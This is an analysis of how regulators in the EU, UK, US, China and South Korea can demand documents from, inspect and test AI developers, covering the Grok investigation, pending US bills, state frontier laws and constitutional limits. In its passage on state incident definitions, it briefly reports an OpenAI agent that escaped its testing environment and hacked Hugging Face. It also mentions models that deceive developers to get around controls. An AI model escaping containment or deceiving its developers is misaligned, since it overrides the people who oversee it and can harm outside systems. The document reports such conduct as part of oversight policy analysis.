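The Commission has used several of these powers on X, Elon Musk's social network. In January 2025, the Commission demanded internal documents on how X recommends posts, sought access to X's commercial APIs, and ordered X to keep records of changes to its algorithms during 2025 (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). In September it asked about Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had produced antisemitic posts that summer.

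Around the start of 2026, X users were using Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok's features until the end of 2026. On 26 January, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X should have sent it a special risk report beforehand. The next steps could include interviews, inspections and interim measures, according to the full press release, reprinted by IT-Online.

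The Commission could reach Grok only because it was part of X. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* notes that the Commission had no direct means at the time of acting against an AI system like Grok. The DSA's systemic-risk duties cover designated services and their "related systems", a term the law does not define. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that whether X's duties extend to Grok depends on what that term covers.

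Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a related system, but none of X's three annual risk reports assessed it. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". This is a good argument for some kind of inspection power, since a regulator relying on X's reports would have had no assessment of Grok's risks.

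The investigation was still open in early December. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no preliminary findings against X over Grok. X can change its chatbot overnight, so this is slow, but it is not unusual for a DSA case. The three that have ended in fines, against X, Temu and AliExpress, took between 19 and 28 months from the opening of proceedings. X is challenging its €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025 for matters unrelated to Grok, in the EU's General Court. The US has asked to intervene in support of X, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

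At that pace, the order to preserve documents may matter more than any of the requests. Unless the Commission extends the order, it will expire before a Grok case of typical length ends.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules. The Commission will then be able to use Article 69 of the DSA to check how OpenAI handles ChatGPT's systemic risks. This could let its officials enter OpenAI's offices, which the AI Act's provisions on models do not allow.

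### Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies mainly to search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. Under section 100, Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, can use an information notice to demand documents or answers. It can also require a company to let officials watch remotely, in real time, as its algorithms run or as it performs a test. This is closer to testing a model than anything in the GDPR, although the company still operates the system.

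Under section 104 of the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a "skilled person" report, like those UK financial regulators can order, and the company pays for it. Schedule 12 allows officials to enter premises and carry out audits. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers, who can be prosecuted if the company does not comply.

In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks and another £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. The second fine is far below the legal maximum, but it shows that Ofcom will penalise companies separately for not responding. Other foreign companies have disputed that they must answer Ofcom at all.

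Ofcom also opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, two weeks before the Commission did. But Ofcom explained that it could not investigate every chatbot, because the Act did not cover those that only talked to their own user, did not search the web and could not produce pornography. The government said in February that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

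### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, if it has reason to believe that someone holds material relevant to such a practice. The recipient can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

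In July 2023 the press published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or harmed people by generating false statements about them. It asked where the training data came from, how OpenAI tested and corrected its models, and what complaints the company had received. It also asked about the March 2023 bug that had prompted the Italian inquiry. The FTC announced no charges against OpenAI over the next two years, and it does not usually explain why an investigation has led to no public action.

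Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to write special reports on their business and practices, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test the chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and how they enforce their age limits.

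Section 6(b) orders usually lead to a study. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. The FTC can still use what it learns from them in a later enforcement case, so a company has reason to answer carefully even if the daily penalty is trivial. Neither a 6(b) order nor a civil investigative demand provides for officials to run their own tests on a model.

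### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections. On request, they must explain the source, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also give officials the necessary technical and data support. The officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

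Article 19 addresses training data more directly than the EU's rules on evaluating models. But Chinese regulators do much of their scrutiny before an inspection would be necessary, because services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

An earlier draft of the measures included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version relies on warnings, correction orders, suspensions and penalties under other Chinese laws. In 2024, for example, the internet regulator in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, warned the operator of an AI writing website over prohibited content and suspended the writing function for 15 days. The published cases tend to be about prohibited content, so they provide little evidence of how closely inspectors examine a company's training data.

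South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand documents or investigate when it discovers or suspects certain violations, or receives a complaint about them. Its officials may enter a company's offices and examine records and other materials. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

The Act allows fines for companies that ignore a corrective order issued after an inspection, but not for companies that refuse to let officials in. This is odd because officials who are kept out will find it harder to establish that anything needs correcting. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, during which it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The Act's inspection power is therefore largely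 untested.

### A virus model with no users to protect

Suppose a company trains a model only on the genetic sequences of viruses and sells it to a few laboratories. The model contains no personal data and has harmed nobody, but officials fear it could help someone design a more dangerous virus. They want a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do this.

A data protection authority could ask enough questions to confirm that the model contains no personal data, but would then have to stop. The DSA and the Online Safety Act would not apply, because the company runs no platform or search engine. If OpenAI added the same ability to ChatGPT, the Commission would have a much stronger case, since the DSA's systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public security and public health. China's measures exclude models that are not offered to the public.

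South Korea comes closer, because it requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce safety risks even if nobody has been hurt. But the requirement starts at 10^26 training operations, and a specialised biology model would probably fall far below that threshold.

The FTC may have the broadest authority. If the company had advertised its model as safe, the FTC could use a civil investigative demand to ask for the tests behind that claim. With a 6(b) order, it could ask for the results of every evaluation the company had run, even if the company had made no such claim. But it probably could not use either to force the company to run a new evaluation, so a developer that had never tested its model for this danger could truthfully reply that it had no results to send.

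## Inspection and testing powers proposed or enacted in the United States

No federal law gives US officials a specific power to inspect frontier models. President Biden came closest to creating one in 2023, with an executive order that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Members of Congress have since proposed several replacements, but none has passed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on public disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, private audits.

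### The 2023 reporting order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records and premises. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department had used the section for decades to survey industries that supply the armed forces.

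Biden's order used only the power to demand reports. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, so the order might have covered the virus model imagined above, but it did not let officials test that model.

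In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required the reporting every quarter. Companies would have told the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which a company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

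Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to regulate a civilian technology, and that Biden was using it to avoid asking Congress for a new law. Section 705 is broadly worded, and the government could cite its long history of compulsory surveys. But a survey covers an industry at one point in time, whereas the proposed rule had no end date and looked more like permanent supervision. No court ever decided whether the Act authorized the rule. Critics also worried about security, because a single government database describing how every leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to spies. The bureau asked for comments on how to store the information safely.

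Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The Defense Production Act itself did not change, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### Who would do the inspecting

A bill introduced in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. More recent proposals would assign this oversight to existing agencies or private organisations.

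| Proposal | Who examines | What the developer must provide | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Code, training data, weights and details of the architecture, on request | Before release | At least $1 million a day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | National Security Agency | The model, its weights and the software needed to run it | At least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply |
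| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted materials and other necessary information | Every six months | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Every year for audits, at least every six months for verifiers' reports | Up to $1 million a day |

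Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill. The programme would include classified tests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those people use in the real world. The department has experience with classified work because it runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons.

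This bill would give officials deeper access than any other federal proposal. It expressly covers training data, unlike the EU's rules on evaluating models.

Developers could not release a model, even as a free download, unless they had complied with the programme. Compliance seems to require only taking part and supplying what the department requests, so a company could apparently still release a model that performed alarmingly. For extreme cases, the bill would require the department to draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

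The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the committee had not acted on it by June 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

### Access for the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would assign the testing of frontier models to the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA). A developer would have to give the centre access to a frontier model, including the weights, configuration files and any software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The developer would not have to provide training data or internal records, so the NSA could test what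 a model can do but could not check whether the company had followed its own safety procedures.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop tests to determine which capabilities meet that description. Defining models by capability avoids the weaknesses of a threshold based on computing power, but it makes the duty less predictable. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not delay the duty until they are ready, so in the first months a developer would have to guess whether its model was covered.

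If a developer skips the 21 days, the director of NIST refers the case to the Attorney General, who must give the developer seven days to fix the violation before suing. The developer can do so by withdrawing the model from the market and giving the NSA access. A company could therefore release a model without telling anyone, wait for the Attorney General's letter, do both within a week and pay no fine. It would lose some customers' goodwill, which may be a better deterrent than the fine. At the minimum rate, the fine for a full year of violations would be $36.5 million.

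The NSA could not block a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that developers would not need government approval or have to fix the problems that testing found. The NSA would offer them nonbinding guidance.

Warner's bill would also open the NSA's testing facility to people outside government. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and the companies that supply them with software could test unreleased models to see how they affected their own systems. Some of the biggest suppliers, such as Microsoft and Google, also build AI models. The bill would let the NSA restrict what researchers publish to protect proprietary information, but a developer would probably care more about which of its rivals could use its model before release.

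### The June 2026 executive order

The government already has a voluntary system for testing models before release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets companies provide certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before their planned release, according to King & Spalding. The 30 days are a maximum, unlike the 21-day minimum in Warner's bill, so a company that offered its model two days before launch would still be taking part.

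King & Spalding thinks the executive branch might impose some form of compulsory review. The current review is voluntary, and Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators were already unhappy in August with how the government was running it. In a letter described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), they questioned the government's standards for judging whether a model threatens national security and its erratic treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the review is voluntary, no statute limits what officials may ask for or explains how they should decide.

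### The FRONTIER Act and its verifiers

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive reports, but private organisations would do the inspecting. The bill does not let officials issue subpoenas, enter premises or test a model themselves.

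Its duties depend on a developer's size. A "large" frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and over the previous three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check whether it is following its published safety framework. The auditor can see any records and systems, and speak to any staff, that it reasonably needs to, but the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

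A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary has licensed. While an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, an IVO judges whether those promises were good enough and whether the company's precautions keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

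The IVO gets access similar to the auditor's, but the developer's security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored". If the developer withholds something important, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the Under Secretary sees them.

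Officials would have a fairly strong power to obtain information through the IVOs, although their questions would have to concern catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat an earlier finding or investigate an incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can then ask for the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", which might include test results, logs and interview notes.

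The penalties for refusing to hand over these papers are less clear. The bill lists the parts of its section on IVOs that can carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, but omits the part that gives officials the unredacted material. This may be a drafting mistake, because the list includes a part that places no duty on developers. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply, but that would take longer.

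The Commerce Secretary would also get the power to suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one, but it could ask the department for a hearing within ten days.

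This power to stop a model does not include a power to examine it. If the department has published methods for assessing such a risk, the Secretary must apply them before making a final finding. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order an IVO to gather the evidence, but for a smaller one, the department would have to rely on audit and incident reports, the developer's summaries and anything else the company agreed to provide.

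Only the emergency power would let any federal official, including the president, restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might welcome this limit after the June order to Anthropic over Mythos 5. But an official could avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as export control.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have required all large frontier developers to have an IVO, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors later limited this requirement to the very largest companies and required the annual audit for the others. They also cut the time for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The June draft's programme for government testing of models was voluntary.

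Some in the industry objected even to private inspection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the July bill for overriding state laws and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a serious safety incident in confidence. However, it gives an employee no way to report that the company is misleading its auditor if the employee knows of no such incident.

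### What three states can demand

California passed its frontier law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three are now law. Each requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and send some information to the state.

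| Law | What the developer must send to officials | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours, and details of ownership and business | No | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety incidents within 72 hours, and details of ownership and business | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |

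California has a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires developers to send summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. These summaries may be the most useful item in the table, since they cover models that the company is using but has not released. California already had this requirement before the June federal draft proposed a similar one, though the Future of Privacy Forum treats the federal version as an addition to the state laws.

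None of the powers that the Future of Privacy Forum describes would let state officials test a model or visit a developer's offices. For officials to receive information about an incident, the developer has to notice it, decide that it meets the legal definition and report it. The attorneys general of California and New York could use their general subpoena powers, but they would first need some reason to suspect that a company had broken the law.

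The state laws also define an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes harm, such as death or injury. The OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face may not have met that part of the definition, because nobody was hurt. It might have met another part, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act would require a report for any loss of control, even if it caused no harm.

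Illinois goes furthest towards inspection because it requires large developers to bring in an independent auditor. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no system for licensing auditors, so the state has less say over who examines a company. The auditor can still discover things that the company would not have reported.

### Federal pre-emption and the November elections

Congress could override these state laws, a power US lawyers call pre-emption, and has come close to doing so more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The narrower draft of June 2026 would have blocked only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years.

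The FRONTIER Act, which has no such time limit, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The ban expressly covers any requirement to provide access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code for an assessment. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, federal officials would have no power to test frontier models, and states could not create such a power themselves. States could still enforce general laws, such as consumer protection laws, and rules to protect children.

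The bill's effect on the three existing laws is less certain, because it forbids states to enforce requirements that impose "new" obligations. A court could take "new" to mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would spare California's law, or any obligation that goes beyond the federal Act. In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

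In September, senators considered a different plan, which would have let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Under this power to demand documents, officials would not have needed to know which ones to request, because the company would have had to make its own case. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government stop the release of models it considered unsafe and would have overridden state AI laws.

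The loss of state laws was a problem for safety campaigners. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for compulsory independent audits, government-set standards, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A separate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

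After the November elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Any bill described here that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it if it passed.

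Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she published a framework for AI legislation that includes a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This suggests that the next Senate bill may rely less on private verifiers.

Congressional committees can already subpoena documents and testimony from companies for their own inquiries, and the majority party normally controls that power. Under the new majority, a committee could demand a developer's test results or incident logs in January without waiting for a new law. Testing a model would be harder because the committee has no technical staff of its own. Companies also have a reason to resist, since the committee can publish what it receives.

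## The objection that a demand is an unlawful search or too broad

A company can object that officials needed a judge's approval before making the demand, or that the demand is too broad. In the US, both objections come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. EU courts instead require a demand to be necessary and to state its purpose.

The US argument against a compulsory inspection law has four steps:

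1. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people.
2. Examining a company's records, premises or models is a search.
3. A search needs a warrant, or at least a chance for the company to get a neutral review before it complies.
4. A law that lets officials inspect without either is therefore unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court held in Hale v. Henkel (1906) that the Fourth Amendment protects companies, although it gives them less privacy than individuals. The objection is fairly weak when officials demand documents and much stronger when they want to enter a company's premises.

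### Demands for documents

In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the FTC demanded reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an earlier order against price-fixing. The producers called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a lenient test. The agency must have authority for its inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Officials don't need a warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing, and the Court would have allowed a demand based on "nothing more than official curiosity".

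The test can be lenient because the company gathers the documents itself and can usually refuse until a court orders it to comply. FTC demands work this way. But the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of such demands, says courts rarely refuse to enforce one and almost never block one before the agency tries to enforce it.

An AI company's strongest objection may be that the agency lacks the authority to make the demand. Under the major questions doctrine, US agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) discuss this doctrine in *Governing AI R&D* and conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. An agency that relied on an old statute, as the Commerce Department did for Biden's reporting order, could lose on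 this point even if its questions were sensible.

Demands that repeat indefinitely are also easier to attack. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month. The judge found that the companies had a privacy interest in these records and that the law was probably an unreasonable search, because it covered nearly every host whether or not the city suspected them of anything. A developer could use the same reasoning against a requirement to send officials usage logs continuously, though the argument would be weaker against a requirement to file a short quarterly report about its own training runs.

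### Entering premises

The leading case on entry is Marshall v. Barlow's (1978). In 1975, the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector look around the working area because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner and struck down the part of the safety law that allowed inspections without a warrant.

This kind of warrant is easy to get because officials don't have to suspect the company of anything. They can instead show a judge that they chose the company under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the accident rate in its industry. An AI inspector could presumably get a warrant by showing that the agency visits every developer above a certain size once a year. Barlow's would therefore add a step to an inspection programme but do little to stop it.

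The Supreme Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect inspections. In New York v. Burger (1987), it let police search a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars without a warrant. Even then, the government must have a substantial interest in the regulation, and inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope, so that it protects the owner roughly as well as a warrant would.

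The Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck it down five to four because hotels had no opportunity for neutral review before facing punishment. The city could have solved the problem with a simple subpoena. Officers could have secured the register until a hearing if they feared that the hotel would alter it.

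The Court also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, even though they need licences and must follow many rules. It noted that it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

Patel is probably a bigger problem for AI legislation than Barlow's. If a daily fine like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill built up while a court considered a developer's objection, few companies could afford to object, and the review would give them little protection.

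### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

AI development probably isn't yet a "closely regulated" industry, the kind the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant. Developers need no federal licence, and the state laws are new and mostly require disclosure. But an industry doesn't have to be old to qualify. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), which upheld mine inspections without warrants, the Supreme Court pointed out that a test based only on age would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

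In Patel, the Court also decided that hotels do not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." A government lawyer could make a much better case that frontier AI does, partly by quoting developers' own safety frameworks, which describe how a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

Congress could strengthen the case by creating a licensing system. Mark and Scher describe one based on how the US certifies aircraft, approves drugs and licenses nuclear reactors, in which developers would have to demonstrate safety before releasing a model. They examine challenges under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law, but not the Fourth Amendment. Licensing might avoid some Fourth Amendment disputes, since a company that applies for a licence submits much of the evidence itself.

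Even if frontier AI became a closely regulated industry, the government would struggle to show that it needed to inspect without a warrant. Police inspect junkyards without warning because stolen parts can disappear overnight. A test before release happens on a known schedule, so a judge could review the government's request first without undermining the test. Surprise makes more sense for logs and messages, which someone could delete, but an order to preserve them would remove much of that risk.

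The limit on inspectors' discretion would be easier to satisfy. Senator Warner's bill would apply to every frontier model, which leaves officials little choice about whom to inspect. A law that let officials demand weights whenever they chose would need more safeguards.

### Testing a running model

No US court appears to have decided whether compulsory access to a running model is more like a demand for documents or an entry onto premises. I expect the answer to depend on how deep the access goes.

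An official who opens an ordinary account and asks an AI system questions is not conducting a search. In Maryland v. Macon (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who walked into a shop and bought magazines had not searched the shop.

An order to send officials a copy of the weights looks more like a demand for documents, because the company prepares the material and can object before handing it over. But Morton Salt concerned records of what companies had already done. Officials who have the weights can run experiments that the company never ran, and they can keep finding new things for years. A court might therefore want to limit how long they keep the copy and what they use it for.

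Live access to a company's servers is closer to entering its premises. Officials choose where to look, and they may see customers' conversations or unreleased work that the company had no chance to remove. A cautious legislature would require a warrant for this access. Without one, the law would at least have to let the company ask a judge to review the demand before it could be penalized for refusing.

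### Demands that punish speech

A demand can pass the Morton Salt test and still violate the First Amendment if officials send it to punish someone for speaking. A recent example is the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the US media.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements on X were appearing next to antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations. In May 2025 the FTC, which said it was investigating advertising boycotts, sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for material including its editorial methods, budgets and communications with other groups. Media Matters sued under the First and Fourth Amendments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand on First Amendment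 grounds.

The recipient of an FTC demand normally cannot challenge it until the FTC asks a court to enforce it. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a divided D.C. Circuit made an exception and left in place a judge's order blocking the demand. Media Matters had shown that the demand was already harming it, because its staff were avoiding some subjects and other groups had stopped working with it.

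To win a retaliation case, a company must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that officials responded in a way that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that its speech caused their response. Courts start by presuming that officials acted in good faith, but Media Matters had unusually good evidence against this. The FTC's chairman had promised to stand up to "the radical left", several senior staff had publicly insulted the group before joining the agency, and the FTC's demand omitted the legally required explanation of what it was investigating.

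The appeals court never gave a final ruling. It heard arguments on 13 April 2026, but the FTC withdrew its demand and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC also agreed never to send a substantially similar demand, according to Media Matters (2026), which says the agency was afraid of losing. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew the demand, and two like it, after settling related claims against major advertisers. The October 2025 order is therefore the appeals court's last analysis of the demand, and the judges stressed that it was preliminary and that the facts were probably unique.

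The U.S. Supreme Court has since made it easier to challenge demands from state officials. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) concerned a New Jersey subpoena for information about donors to a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* explains that the centres could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to order them to comply. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid.

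Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes the Court's view that demands for donors' names can discourage people from supporting a group even if only officials see the names. Keeping disclosures confidential therefore doesn't fully resolve the objection that a demand deters supporters, though it resolves many other objections to inspection.

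An AI developer might rely on these cases if officials demanded its messages with journalists, campaigners or outside researchers after it criticised the government. Its objection would be weaker if the demand followed a known safety incident, because the incident would explain the demand.

### What the EU's courts require

EU law does not generally require officials to get a judge's approval before they inspect a company. In Deutsche Bahn (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission's competition officials could enter business premises without it, because the company could get a full court review afterwards. In Barlow's, by contrast, the US Supreme Court generally required a warrant before inspectors could enter without the company's consent.

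The Commission must still keep to the subject stated in its decision. In Nexans (2012), the EU's General Court partly annulled the Commission's decision to inspect a cable maker. The Commission had good grounds to suspect a cartel in high-voltage undersea and underground cables, but the decision also covered other electric cables. Similarly, the AI Office should not be able to use a suspicion about one product to justify searching everything a company makes.

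Written demands must also state their purpose clearly. In HeidelbergCement (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had described its suspicions vaguely, even though it had been investigating the cement industry for more than two years. The AI Office may therefore have to state its reasons more precisely in later requests than in its first.

The most useful precedent for AI companies is Facebook's dispute with the Commission over search terms. In 2019 competition officials asked the company for internal documents and received only a handful. They then demanded documents containing certain words from 58 employees. After months of negotiation, they replaced this demand in May 2020 with one covering three people, according to *Overview of the Meta v. Commission Case Before the Court* (2026). Refusing could have cost Facebook €8 million a day.

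The search terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Meta, formerly Facebook, later complained of about 2,500 terms in one of its two cases and said it had to produce almost a million documents. The Commission replied that there were only hundreds of terms and that Meta had originally chosen many of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta hits out at EU investigations over 'aberrant' requests for information*.

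Meta lost in May 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) explains that a demand is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose" that the information may help it determine whether a company has broken the rules. The judges examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically attacked in its application and presumed that the others were lawful. They refused to assess the demand as a whole, even though Meta had offered those terms as examples of a wider problem.

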